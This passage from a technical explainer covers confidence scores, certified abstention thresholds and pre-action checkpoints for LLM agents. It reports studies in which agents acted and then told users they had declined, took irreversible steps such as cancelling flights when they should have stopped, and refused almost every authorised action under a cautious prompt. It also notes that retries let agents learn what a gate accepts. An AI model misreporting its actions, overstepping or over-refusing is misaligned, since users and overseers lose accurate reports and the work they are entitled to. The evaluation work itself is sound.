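A predictor can estimate the hit probability from the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the model writes an answer. Subramani and colleagues' method, ACUTE, averages each layer's activations over the tokens of the answer and condenses each average into 10 or 20 numbers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then learns from labelled answers to predict whether an answer is right. Other versions use all the activations of one layer, or measure how similar each layer is to the last.

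The researchers compared methods with a score called EURO, which sets the cut-off at t and values the resulting decisions:

EURO(t) = [(1 − t) · accepted hits + t · rejected misses] / [(1 − t) · all hits + t · all misses]

EURO is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that accepts only misses and rejects only hits. EURO and net benefit rank scorers the same way for the same outputs and t. The table averages EURO over all values of t and over six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Calibration errors are in brackets.

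| Score | Exam questions | Software calls | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.72 (0.17) | 0.53 (0.22) | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Token probability, recalibrated | 0.79 (0.07) | 0.78 (0.02) | 0.77 (0.08) |
| ACUTE, 20 numbers per layer | 0.81 (0.08) | 0.88 (0.06) | 0.78 (0.09) |

On software calls, recalibrated token probabilities have lower calibration error than ACUTE, but ACUTE leads to better decisions. Recalibration moved most scores close to the overall hit rate, so they are accurate on average but give little information about any single call. The difference matters for an agent with a strict threshold. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, EURO for t above two thirds was 0.67 with Platt scaling, 0.69 with isotonic regression and 0.81 with ACUTE.

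ACUTE gained almost nothing on summaries, where all the methods, even raw token probability, scored 0.92 for t above two thirds. EURO scores increase with each rejected miss, so a scorer that rejects almost everything can score high when most outputs are bad. In the purchasing example at t = 0.8, the scorer gets 0.73, but rejecting every order still gets 0.56. Rejecting every order has a net benefit of zero, so net benefit makes it easier to see whether the agent is worth using at all.

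ACUTE adds almost no delay, since writing a software call took 15.75 seconds on average and scoring it took 0.00007 seconds. On Gemma 3 12B, versions trained on 25 labelled calls did better than recalibrated token probabilities trained on 1,000 calls. ACUTE's main limitation is that it needs the model's activations, which a company that rents a model through a provider usually can't see.

### Classifiers on the agent's steps

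An operator who can't see the activations can still train a classifier on the record of what the agent did. *EarlyEval* (2026) uses decision trees to predict success or failure from features of a partial run, with negligible overhead per step. The training and validation data contain different tasks, because otherwise the classifier could memorise which tasks tend to fail.

In *The Geometry of Reasoning Failure*, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin place each piece of an agent's reasoning on a scale from broad plans to fine detail. Their classifier used the shape of the resulting path to predict the failures of SWE-agent, a system that fixes software problems, with an AUROC of 0.89. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.79 for another classifier on SWE-agent runs and 0.66 for run length alone.

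Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin also used their classifier on olympiad science problems, to discard the weak attempts among five that DeepSeek-V3.2 made at each problem. Accuracy rose from 58.2% to 68.0%, about 40% of the gain that a perfect choice among the five would give. But the method failed on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond and on the reasoning of Qwen3-30B, so an operator can't assume it will work with a different model or task.

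A high AUROC may also come from recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent attempted two software tasks ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. Scoring each run by its task's failure rate gives an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but can't separate a good run from a bad one on the same task.

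In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' data, more than 99.93% of the comparisons used to compute the AUROC were between different tasks or models. A score based only on difficulty had an AUROC of up to 0.945. Among runs of the same task by the same model, predictors that used the early part of a run had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.55.

Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found much the same with seven newer models on 500 software problems. The share of other models that failed a problem predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92, while Shi and Assunção's classifiers, which used the agent's steps, reached about 0.62. Adding those classifiers to problem difficulty and model identity did not measurably improve the predictions. Shi and Assunção did not test Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin's classifier, so it is unclear how much of that classifier's 0.89 reflects problem difficulty.

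This matters less for an acceptance threshold, because if the company drafts one order per request, a score that identifies hard requests still keeps many bad orders from going out. But a score that takes less compute might work as well. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor that reached 0.786 on software tasks from the problem description alone, before the agent had started. Deciding whether to stop or repeat a run is harder, because that requires telling good runs from bad ones on the same task.

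### A second model as verifier

A separate language model can read the request and the finished work and judge whether the work is correct. This adds at least one model call, which may have to cover a long record of steps. The probabilities that a second model gave to complete customer-service runs, described in the first section, had an AUROC of 0.679. Such a verifier can also judge something narrower than correctness, such as whether a clinical agent has gathered enough evidence (covered in a later section).

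Tests of a verifier can leave out how often it flags good runs. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) tested an evaluator on 73 agent runs, all of which had failed. The test measures how many failures the evaluator catches, but an evaluator that flagged every run would get a perfect result. The company would also need to know how many good orders the evaluator flags, since each one goes to the clerk unnecessarily.

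### Training a model to rank its own answers

Stated confidence may improve if training rewards models for being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* introduces RLSR, in which the model answers questions and states its confidence, and the training algorithm ranks a batch of 1,536 answers by that confidence. A right answer earns a reward and a wrong one an equal penalty, and both are larger for answers ranked as more confident. The weight is about 0.7 for an answer in the middle of the ranking and 7.9 for the most confident one. AURC gives errors the same weights.

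The comparison included two other training methods, RLVR and RLCR. RLVR rewards only right answers. RLCR also subtracts from that reward the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which encourages calibration. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on HotpotQA questions. The "other tasks" are six sets of questions on mathematics, science, trivia and common sense.

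| Training | AURC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy of top 10%, HotpotQA | AURC, other tasks | Accuracy of top 10%, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 0.44 | 59.1% |
| RLVR | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.47 | 52.6% |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 0.46 | 53.5% |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 0.41 | 62.0% |

RLSR ranks answers best, and RLCR is best calibrated. The RLSR model's average stated confidence was 0.89 on questions that all the trained models got right and 0.52 on questions that they all got wrong. The gap is useful for ranking, but 0.52 is much too high for wrong answers. RLSR's advantage shrinks on other tasks, where its top-ranked 10% of answers are only three percentage points more accurate than the untrained model's. After training on mathematics, RLSR again had the lowest AURC on other tasks, at 0.45, compared with 0.47 for RLCR and 0.49 for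 the untrained model. All of these accuracies are too low for a company that needs 80%.

The researchers also compared the methods on the medical exam at a target accuracy of 75%. They chose a threshold for each model on 1,272 questions and applied it to 1,273 others. The RLSR model answered 3.0% of these (about 38 questions) with 78.9% accuracy, and the RLCR model answered 1.4% (about 18) with 72.2%. With so few answers, the 95% interval for RLSR's accuracy runs from about 64% to 89%, so we can't conclude that it would keep meeting the target.

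Mao, Durand and colleagues (*SelectLLM*, 2026) also build selective prediction into training, by improving the model's performance on the questions it chooses to answer. They report better abstention than standard baselines on TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and MedConceptsQA. These are question sets, so the results don't show whether the method works for agents that act in many steps.

Training a model to judge which problems it can solve can also make it worse at solving them. When Yang and colleagues trained models to copy labels marking which problems they could solve, the models kept on average only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct decisions about whether to attempt a problem, kept all of their original performance.

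### Signals compared on the same questions

Yang and colleagues tested how well several signals identified the mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B could solve. They scored each signal by macro F1, which gives equal weight to solvable and unsolvable problems. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76. Agreement between five answers scored 0.78 and semantic entropy across five answers scored 0.75, so the extra answers helped very little. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.80 before attempting a solution, while untrained methods that used only the question scored at most 0.57.

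The probability of the whole answer can rank answers much worse than semantic entropy does. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) compares them on Llama 3.2 3B using excess AURC, where zero is a perfect ranking. On trivia questions, whole-answer probability scored 0.194 and semantic entropy 0.045. On one set of medical questions, their scores were close (0.225 and 0.210). Two probes did worse than semantic entropy on all three question sets. ACUTE's baselines did not include semantic entropy, so its good results don't show that activations are the better signal in general.

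Agreement between runs has the most direct support as a way to rank an agent's work, although its AUROC in the HotpotQA test was only 0.62 to 0.78. Operators who run the model themselves should probably try a classifier on its activations first, because this did well on software calls and adds almost no computation per output. Stated confidence is the weakest choice if the model hasn't been trained to give it.

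None of the raw signals can be read as a probability. Recalibrated token probabilities and ACUTE came closest, with average calibration errors of 0.02 to 0.09 on the kinds of task their training data came from. Whichever signal it uses, the purchasing company therefore needs a sample of checked orders before it can set its cut-off equal to t. It will also need new samples later, because scores can become less reliable after deployment.

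## How can a threshold be chosen so that the error rate holds on new cases?

Suppose a clerk has checked all 1,000 purchase orders in the example, and the company wants to use them to set a cut-off that keeps violations to at most 2% of the future orders it accepts. It could use the loosest cut-off that met this cap in the sample, which is 0.85. Nine of the 600 orders accepted at that cut-off, or 1.5%, were violations. However, the cap applies to future orders, and their violation rate may be higher.

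### Why the loosest passing cut-off fails

The violation rate observed in a sample varies by chance. If the true rate at some cut-off is slightly above 2%, nearly half of all samples will still show less than 2%. Trying many cut-offs makes this worse, because a company that keeps the loosest one that passes will tend to pick one where its sample happened to contain few errors.

Zhou and Wang measured how often this method fails in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026). In each simulated trial, they set a cut-off using 200 labelled cases and tested it on 5,000 new ones. With an error limit of 5%, the loosest passing cut-off exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials. The table compares this cut-off with one based on an exact confidence bound, which the next part explains.

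| Error rate if everything is accepted | Error limit | Loosest passing cut-off: accepted | Trials over the limit | Exact bound: accepted | Trials over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 98.2% | 9% | 54.5% | 0% |
| 30% | 5% | 40.1% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 20% | 83.1% | 59% | 48.1% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 45.4% | 54% | 4.3% | 0% |

The same happened with real detectors. The loosest passing cut-off broke its limit in 20% to 68% of random splits for a detector of faulty machine sounds, and in 34% to 52% for a detector of AI-generated images.

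### An upper bound on the true rate

To be safe, the company needs to know how high the true violation rate could plausibly be, given its sample. The *exact binomial bound*, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, answers this. With x errors among n accepted cases, the upper bound u at confidence 1 − δ is the solution of

Σ (from j = 0 to x) of C(n, j) · uʲ · (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. The left side is the chance of seeing x or fewer errors if the true rate is u. At any higher rate, so few errors would be even less likely.

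For nine violations in 600 orders and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 2.6%, so the sample does not establish that the rate is below 2%. Six violations would have put the bound below 2%. If the observed rate stayed at 1.5%, the company would need to check roughly 2,200 accepted orders to bring the bound down to 2%.

With no violations at all, the equation reduces to (1 − u)ⁿ = δ. To certify a cap α, the company therefore needs

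n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Even if the agent commits no violations, it takes 149 accepted orders to show with 95% confidence that its violation rate is below a cap of 2%, and 2,995 for a cap of 0.1%. A single violation raises both numbers.

Some methods instead use Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed rate. This bound is easy to calculate but much looser when errors are rare. With no violations observed, meeting a 2% cap would require 3,745 accepted orders instead of 149. In Zhou and Wang's simulations, using the Hoeffding bound led to no accepted cases in any of the four settings in the table.

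### The procedure, step by step

The exact bound applies to one cut-off chosen in advance. To search several, the company can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the error limit α, the tolerated chance of failure δ, and K candidate cut-offs, before seeing which outputs are right.
2. Run the agent on *calibration data*, which are cases that nobody used to train the agent or its scorer, and label every output as right or wrong.
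3. At each cut-off, count the accepted outputs n and the errors x among them.
4. Calculate the exact upper bound at each cut-off, using δ/K in place of δ.
5. Use the loosest cut-off whose bound is at most α.
6. If no cut-off passes, withhold everything.

Dividing δ by K is the *Bonferroni correction*. Each bound has at most a δ/K chance of being too low, so the chance that any of them is too low is at most δ. If none is too low, every cut-off that passes is safe, including the loosest. The chosen cut-off is called a *certified threshold*.

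The company has five candidate cut-offs. With δ = 5%, it calculates each bound at the 99% level:

| Cut-off | Accepted orders | Observed miss rate | Upper bound | Observed violation rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 5% | 8.7% | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| 0.85 | 600 | 10% | 13.2% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.70 | 800 | 15% | 18.2% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| 0.50 | 920 | 19.6% | 22.8% | 3.4% | 5.0% |
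| 0.25 | 1,000 | 24% | 27.3% | 4.7% | 6.5% |

If the company wants a miss rate of at most 10%, it has to use the cut-off of 0.95 and accept 30% of orders, even though the miss rate in the sample was exactly 10% at 0.85. No cut-off meets the 2% cap on violations. Raising the cut-off from 0.85 to 0.95 lowers the observed violation rate but halves the number of orders used to estimate it, so the upper bound on the violation rate rises.

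The correction requires much more data when there are many candidate cut-offs. Zhou and Wang treated all 200 calibration scores as possible cut-offs and set δ at 10%. To certify a 10% error limit, they needed at least 73 accepted cases without an error, compared with 22 for a single cut-off. The correction is stricter than necessary because neighbouring cut-offs accept nearly the same cases and their bounds tend to fail together.

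*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids the multiple-testing correction. The operator starts with the strictest cut-off, tests each one at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. An unsafe cut-off can pass only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most δ. But the strictest cut-off must accept enough cases. For a 2% cap on the error rate at 95% confidence, a first cut-off that accepts fewer than 149 calibration cases always fails and ends the search.

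### From image classifiers to language models

Geifman and El-Yaniv used the exact bound to set thresholds for neural networks that classify images. Their algorithm finds a cut-off by binary search, so with m calibration cases it tries only about log₂ m cut-offs and divides δ by that number. With 5,000 cases, it tries 13 cut-offs instead of 5,000. Which cut-offs it tries depends on earlier results, but dividing δ by the smaller number is safe if raising the cut-off never raises the true error rate. That condition is missing from the paper's proof.

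The experiments used a δ of 0.001. They used about 5,000 images for calibration with the CIFAR collections and 25,000 with ImageNet, and the same number of different images for testing. A "top five" prediction counts as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses.

| Images | Error limit | Error among accepted | Accepted fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
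| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 5% | 4.13% | 44.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 9.38% | 59.5% |
| ImageNet, top five | 2% | 1.89% | 59.4% |
| ImageNet, best guess | 10% | 9.88% | 65.0% |

*Learn then Test* (2021), by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, made the approach more general. For each candidate setting, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate exceeds the limit. Any procedure that limits the chance of even one false rejection, such as the Bonferroni correction or fixed-sequence testing, then gives a set of safe settings, and the operator can pick the most useful. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, the guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the model or the distribution of the data. A poor scorer does, however, lead to fewer accepted outputs.

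*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models. It accepts a cut-off only if that cut-off and every stricter one pass, which is why it uses the full δ. Taken literally, this rule would certify nothing, because a cut-off that accepts a single calibration answer has an upper bound on its error rate of at least 95% at δ = 0.05. In practice, the search has to start at a less strict cut-off that accepts more answers.

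The COIN experiments tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA. Across 100 random splits into calibration and test halves, the average error rate among accepted answers stayed below the target. With Qwen2.5-14B and a 15% target on CommonsenseQA, COIN accepted 85% of the correct answers, compared with 49% for an earlier method called conformal alignment.

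In one COIN result, with Vicuna-13B and a 25% target error rate, Hoeffding's bound kept 92% of right answers and the exact bound kept only 79%, even though the exact bound can never force a stricter cut-off. The scoring probably explains this, because it counts a split as zero if its test error exceeds the target. The exact bound allows error rates closer to the target, so more of its splits end up slightly above it.

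Dong and Shinnou (2026) describe a similar method, CIC, in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. Their proof uses a fixed set of cut-offs and the δ/K correction, but their experiments use the full δ, and the published algorithm continues past failing cut-offs instead of stopping at the first one. The proof therefore does not cover the version they tested. The table shows CommonsenseQA results with the exact bound over 100 random splits.

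| Model | Error if it answers everything | Target | Error among accepted | Right answers accepted | Accepted fraction (estimated) | Splits with no passing cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 5% | 4.3% | 57.2% | 47% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 10% | 9.2% | 76.6% | 66% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 5% | 4.1% | 39.1% | 30% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 10% | 9.0% | 60.8% | 49% | 0 |
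| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 5% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 3% | 86 |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 10% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 9% | 0 |

Dong and Shinnou describe the figures in the fifth column as shares of all answers. But *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly identical TriviaQA figures for the same bound and describes them as shares of right answers. The accepted fractions in the table are estimates based on the assumption that the fifth column also shows shares of right answers.

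For Vicuna-13B, calibration found a cut-off for the 5% target in only 14 splits, and the average error in those was 5.5%. This can happen even with a valid method. The guarantee limits how often calibration produces an unsafe cut-off, and it counts a calibration that finds no cut-off as safe, so it does not ensure that 95% of the cut-offs that pass are safe. When calibration nearly always fails, the few successes may be luck. A company that tries one scorer after another until something passes should include all those attempts in K.

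### A linear limit on accepted errors

LEC stands for "linear expectation constraints". It replaces the confidence bound with a simpler condition. Let s be 1 if an output is accepted and 0 if not, and let e be 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The error rate among accepted outputs is the expected value of s · e divided by the expected value of s. The operator wants

E[s · e] / E[s] ≤ α

Multiplying by E[s] and moving everything to one side gives

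E[s · (e − α)] ≤ 0

An accepted error adds 1 − α to this total, an accepted hit subtracts α, and a withheld output adds nothing. LEC applies the constraint to the n accepted calibration cases, with a safety margin of 1:

Σ (eᵢ − α) ≤ −1, which is the same as x ≤ α · n − 1

It then uses the loosest cut-off that meets this condition. The margin is meant to cover one new case, which can add at most 1 − α.

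With a 2% cap on violations, LEC allows 11 among 600 orders. The company has nine, so it can accept 60% of orders, whereas the exact bound certified nothing. If there are no violations, LEC needs only 50 accepted cases for a 2% cap, while the exact bound needs 149. With a 10% limit on misses, LEC allows 59 in 600. The company has 60, so it has to use the cut-off of 0.95.

Wang and colleagues tested LEC on 10,000 questions from CommonsenseQA and 8,000 from TriviaQA, using 500 random splits. These are the TriviaQA results for Qwen2.5-3B with a 10% target. The error rate for Hoeffding's bound comes from Dong and Shinnou, and the accepted fractions are again estimates.

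| Rule | Average error among accepted | Right answers accepted | Accepted fraction (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's bound | 6.4% | 38.8% | 35% |
| Exact bound | 8.8% | 52.2% | 48% |
| LEC | 9.9% | 60.0% | 56% |

On CommonsenseQA with a 5% target, LEC accepted 20.3% of answers from Qwen2.5-3B, 33.4% from Llama-3.1-8B and 50.7% from Qwen2.5-7B. For another model, OpenChat-3.5, the average error was 4.97%.

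LEC can also set thresholds for two models together, where the second model answers a question if the first is too uncertain. With a 5% error limit, adding Llama-3.1-8B raised the accepted fraction for Qwen2.5-3B from 20.3% to 33.9%. But the pair gave 1,610 right answers, only slightly more than the 1,579 from Llama alone. Setting each model's threshold separately did not keep the combined error within the limit.

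The proof behind LEC has a gap because it treats the new case and the calibration cases as interchangeable, even though the cut-off depends only on the calibration cases. *Conformal risk control*, the method LEC adapts, deals with this by considering only losses that never fall as the operator accepts more cases. LEC does not meet this condition, because each extra hit subtracts α from its total.

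The theorem's bound on the error rate fails if the company's scores are random. Suppose 24% of orders are misses at every cut-off and the target is 10%. The ten highest-scoring calibration orders will all be hits with probability 0.76¹⁰, or about 6%. When they are, LEC finds a passing cut-off, and 24% of the new orders it accepts will be misses. When LEC finds no passing cut-off, it accepts nothing, so the average error rate among accepted orders stays at 24%. The scores in the experiments were informative, which may be why the average errors stayed within their targets.

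### What the guarantee covers

Even if its proof were sound, LEC would offer a weaker guarantee than the exact bound. LEC is meant to keep the error rate within the limit on average over possible calibration sets, while the exact bound is meant to keep it within the limit for at least 95% of them. LEC's average error over 500 splits was 4.97% against a target of 5%, so a large share of the splits were probably above the target. A company usually calibrates once and then uses the result for months, so its own error rate could stay above the limit all that time even if the average over calibration sets is within it.

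Guarantees also differ in whether they cover errors among accepted outputs or errors over all outputs. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calls the second kind "effective" risk, which is the same as the generalised risk in the section on curves.

These differences matter a great deal in the example. With a 2% cap on violations, the company can accept:

| | Holds for 95% of calibration sets | Holds on average |
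|---|---|---|
| Violations among accepted orders | nothing | 600 orders (LEC) |
| Violations among all orders | 600 orders | 800 orders |

The bottom right cell uses conformal risk control, which requires (x + 1)/(N + 1) ≤ α, where x is the number of accepted violations among N calibration orders. Accepting 800 orders gives 20/1,001, just under 2%. The proof is valid here because accepting more orders can never reduce the number of accepted violations. But this limit is on accepted violations as a share of all orders, and 19 of the 800 accepted orders were violations, which is 2.4%. A company that promised its suppliers or auditors "at most 2%" would need to say which of these four things it meant.

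### How much any method must withhold

A better bound or a larger sample cannot remove the need to abstain if the agent makes too many errors. Let μ be the average loss if the operator accepts everything, α the target and M the largest loss a single output can have. If the operator accepts a fraction A, the average loss is at most α among accepted outputs and at most M among withheld ones. Together these have to account for all of μ:

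μ ≤ α · A + M · (1 − A)

Solving for the withheld fraction gives

1 − A ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α)

For hits and misses, M is 1. The company's overall miss rate is μ = 0.24, so to reach a 10% miss rate it must withhold at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of its orders. Only a perfect ranking would achieve this minimum, which comes from solving the limit *a*/*c* on the accepted hit rate, given in the section on curves, for the withheld share. The company's scorer reaches 10% by withholding 40% of orders, but the company must withhold 70% to certify that rate with 1,000 checked orders. A better scorer could reduce the withheld share by up to 24 percentage points, and a large enough sample could reduce it by up to 30.

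Kotte's version also covers partial errors. Suppose the loss is the share of fields an agent fills in wrongly, and no output has more than half its fields wrong. Then M is 0.5, and with the same μ and α, the operator has to withhold at least 35% of outputs, which is more than before because each withheld output removes less error.

Kotte tested certification on 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, with targets of at most 20%. The six open models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the tasks were finding names in text, answering questions, classification and extracting structured data. The table shows the minimum withheld share for a 10% target, based on the average loss of five of the models.

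| Task | Average loss | Minimum withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data extraction | 3.3% | 0% |
| Names in news text (CoNLL) | 35.6% | 28.4% |
| Humanities exam questions | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| TriviaQA | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| Natural Questions | 80.4% | 78.2% |

Kotte compared three certificates on 716 combinations. Hoeffding's bound certified 51, the empirical Bernstein bound, which is tighter when losses vary little, certified 72, and a betting method certified 80. The betting method starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + κ(α − r) after each case, where r is the loss on that case and κ is the size of the bet. If the true average loss is α or more, the stake has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ, so the method certifies the cut-off when the stake reaches that level. In the main run, none of the certified combinations exceeded its target on the test data.

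Kotte attributes the low numbers mainly to average losses above the target. But with the minimum for CoNLL, an operator could still accept up to 71.6% of outputs, so that minimum can't explain why a method certifies nothing. Weak scores are one likely reason. The search may be another, because it starts at the strictest cut-off that accepts at least 20 calibration cases and stops at the first failure. With 20 cases and δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's bound is at least 27% even if all 20 are right, so the search for a 10% target ends at its first step unless many outputs share the top scores.

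### The assumption behind every certificate

All these methods assume that the new cases and the calibration cases are *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. The exact bound also requires the cases to be independent. Ten copies of the same office-chair order shouldn't count as ten cases, because the agent will probably get them all right or all wrong.

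Every result above for language models comes from splitting one dataset at random, which makes the two halves exchangeable by construction. A company has no guarantee that next month's orders will be exchangeable with its past orders. A later section covers what happens when they differ, and the next one covers agents that act repeatedly, where checking the same limit many times needs its own correction.

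The certificate also depends on the labels in the calibration data. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if its similarity to the reference answer scored at least 0.6. Their 10% target therefore limits the share of answers that score below 0.6, which may differ from the share that a person would call wrong. If a clerk at the purchasing company overlooks one violation in three, a certified rate of 2% would correspond to a true rate of about 3%.

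## What changes when an agent acts in steps or can try again?

The certificates in the previous section limit errors among finished outputs that the operator can still withhold. But an agent may change something in the world before it finishes. Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent to cancel an order for office chairs and buy them from a cheaper supplier. The agent cancels the order and then learns that the cheaper supplier has none in stock. The company can reject the agent's final report, but that doesn't restore the cancelled order.

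The company therefore has to apply its threshold before any action it can't undo. For an action it can undo, the threshold depends on what undoing it costs. If a good order gains €10 and a bad one loses €40, the company breaks even when an order has a 0.8 probability of being good. If the company always notices a bad order in time and can cancel it for €5, the break-even probability drops to 5/15, or about 0.33.

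### Do agents notice when they should stop?

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 sandboxes, which are simulated systems where mistakes do no harm. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so the agent should act in one and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. In 166 pairs, the reason to stop, such as a missing parameter, is visible from the start. In the other 97, it emerges only when the agent uses its tools. For example, a file's metadata might give its version as 2024 while an official register gives 2025.

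A pair counts as correct only if the agent handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random scores at most 25%. For the 131 pairs where the task is to change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, the researchers checked the log for the critical action and had a language model judge the agent's reply. In the other 132 pairs, the task is to report something, so the researchers relied on the language model's judgment alone.

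| Model | Acts when it should | Abstains when it should | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. The top two models are tied, but at an exchange rate of 4, with every failure to abstain counted as a miss, Gemini 3.1 Pro is better if fewer than about one request in five contains a reason to stop, and Claude Opus 4.7 is better above that share.

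When the reason to stop emerged during the task, 74% of failures came after a tool had already given the agent that information. Agents were no more careful when a task would change something. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of those tasks and 61.8% of tasks that asked for a report. The type of problem mattered more than when it appeared. On average, models got 67% of pairs right when the agent lacked a necessary tool, but 28% when sources contradicted each other.

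Liu and colleagues sorted the runs in which the agent should have abstained by what it did and what it told the user:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Took no critical action and told the user it was declining | 59.9% |
| Took no critical action but did not say it was declining | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Acted, then claimed to have declined | 2.6% |

An operator who read only the final replies would count the 115 runs in the last row as safe. Runs like these made up 10.1% of GPT-5.1's runs on tasks that would change something, and 8.6% of GPT-5.2's. On one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. On another, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

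The newest models in the test were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Later models may do better, but newer models did not always improve on their predecessors at abstaining. Correct abstention rose by 13 percentage points in newer Claude models and 22 points in newer Gemini models, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining. Each model attempted each task only once. Software generated the tasks, although three human reviewers each judged at least 94% of a sample of 100 pairs to be well designed.

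### A checkpoint before each action

The benchmark tests an agent's own decision to stop. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose a checkpoint outside the agent. It runs after the agent has chosen a tool call and before the call takes effect, and it looks for three kinds of gap:

- **Missing information.** The checkpoint blocks the call if a required field is empty, such as the amount of a bonus.
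- **Unconfirmed state.** It checks up to five times, half a second apart, whether an earlier step has worked.
- **Missing authority.** A separate language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user has approved this specific action. It can't see the agent's reasoning, so a manipulated agent can't easily mislead it.

When the checkpoint blocks a call, the agent asks for the missing detail, makes one limited check or hands the case to a person.

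The researchers tested seven models on 144 simulated scenarios in personnel management and computer operations. The agent should have paused in 120 of them, and in the other 24 the user had supplied everything it needed. Each cell below shows the share of hazardous scenarios blocked, then the share of authorised actions completed.

| Model | No safety instruction | Instruction in the prompt | Checkpoint |
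|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% / 70.8% | 77.5% / 79.2% | 90.0% / 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |

An instruction to pause when necessary made GPT-4o refuse 23 of the 24 authorised actions. The checkpoint blocked more hazards than the instruction for all seven models, and let GPT-4o complete 22 of the 24. However, Llama completed four fewer authorised actions with the checkpoint than with no instruction.

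These completion rates are imprecise because there were only 24 authorised scenarios. For 18 completed out of 24, the 95% interval is about 53% to 90%. The hazard figures may understate safety. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian suggest that in some of the remaining cases the agent refused without calling a tool, so the checkpoint had nothing to block.

The two studies' scores aren't comparable, because the checkpoint faced only the kinds of gap it was built to find. Liu and colleagues match those gaps to five of their own eight scenarios; the other three are conflicting constraints, missing tools and risks that emerge during the task. A purchasing company could easily list the required fields for each of its few tools, but with hundreds of tools, writing and maintaining these rules would become a substantial job.

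### Why retries weaken a gate

Some agents can try again when a check rejects their work. This raises the chance of a good result, but it also gives bad work more chances to get through. If a gate wrongly accepts a share f of bad attempts, the chance that it accepts at least one of n independent bad attempts is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For f = 2% and n = 20, this is 33%. Suppose 100 requests are impossible to fulfil because no supplier sells the item within budget. The gate lets through about two bad orders if the agent gets one attempt at each request, and about 33 if it gets up to 20.

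To keep the total risk at 2% over 20 attempts, the gate could accept only about 0.1% of bad attempts, and a threshold that strict would also reject many good ones. If the agent makes the same mistake every time and the gate always gives it the same score, retries add no risk. But if the agent learns from each rejection what the gate accepts, the risk can grow faster than the formula predicts, as a later section explains.

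### Evidence that stays valid whenever one stops

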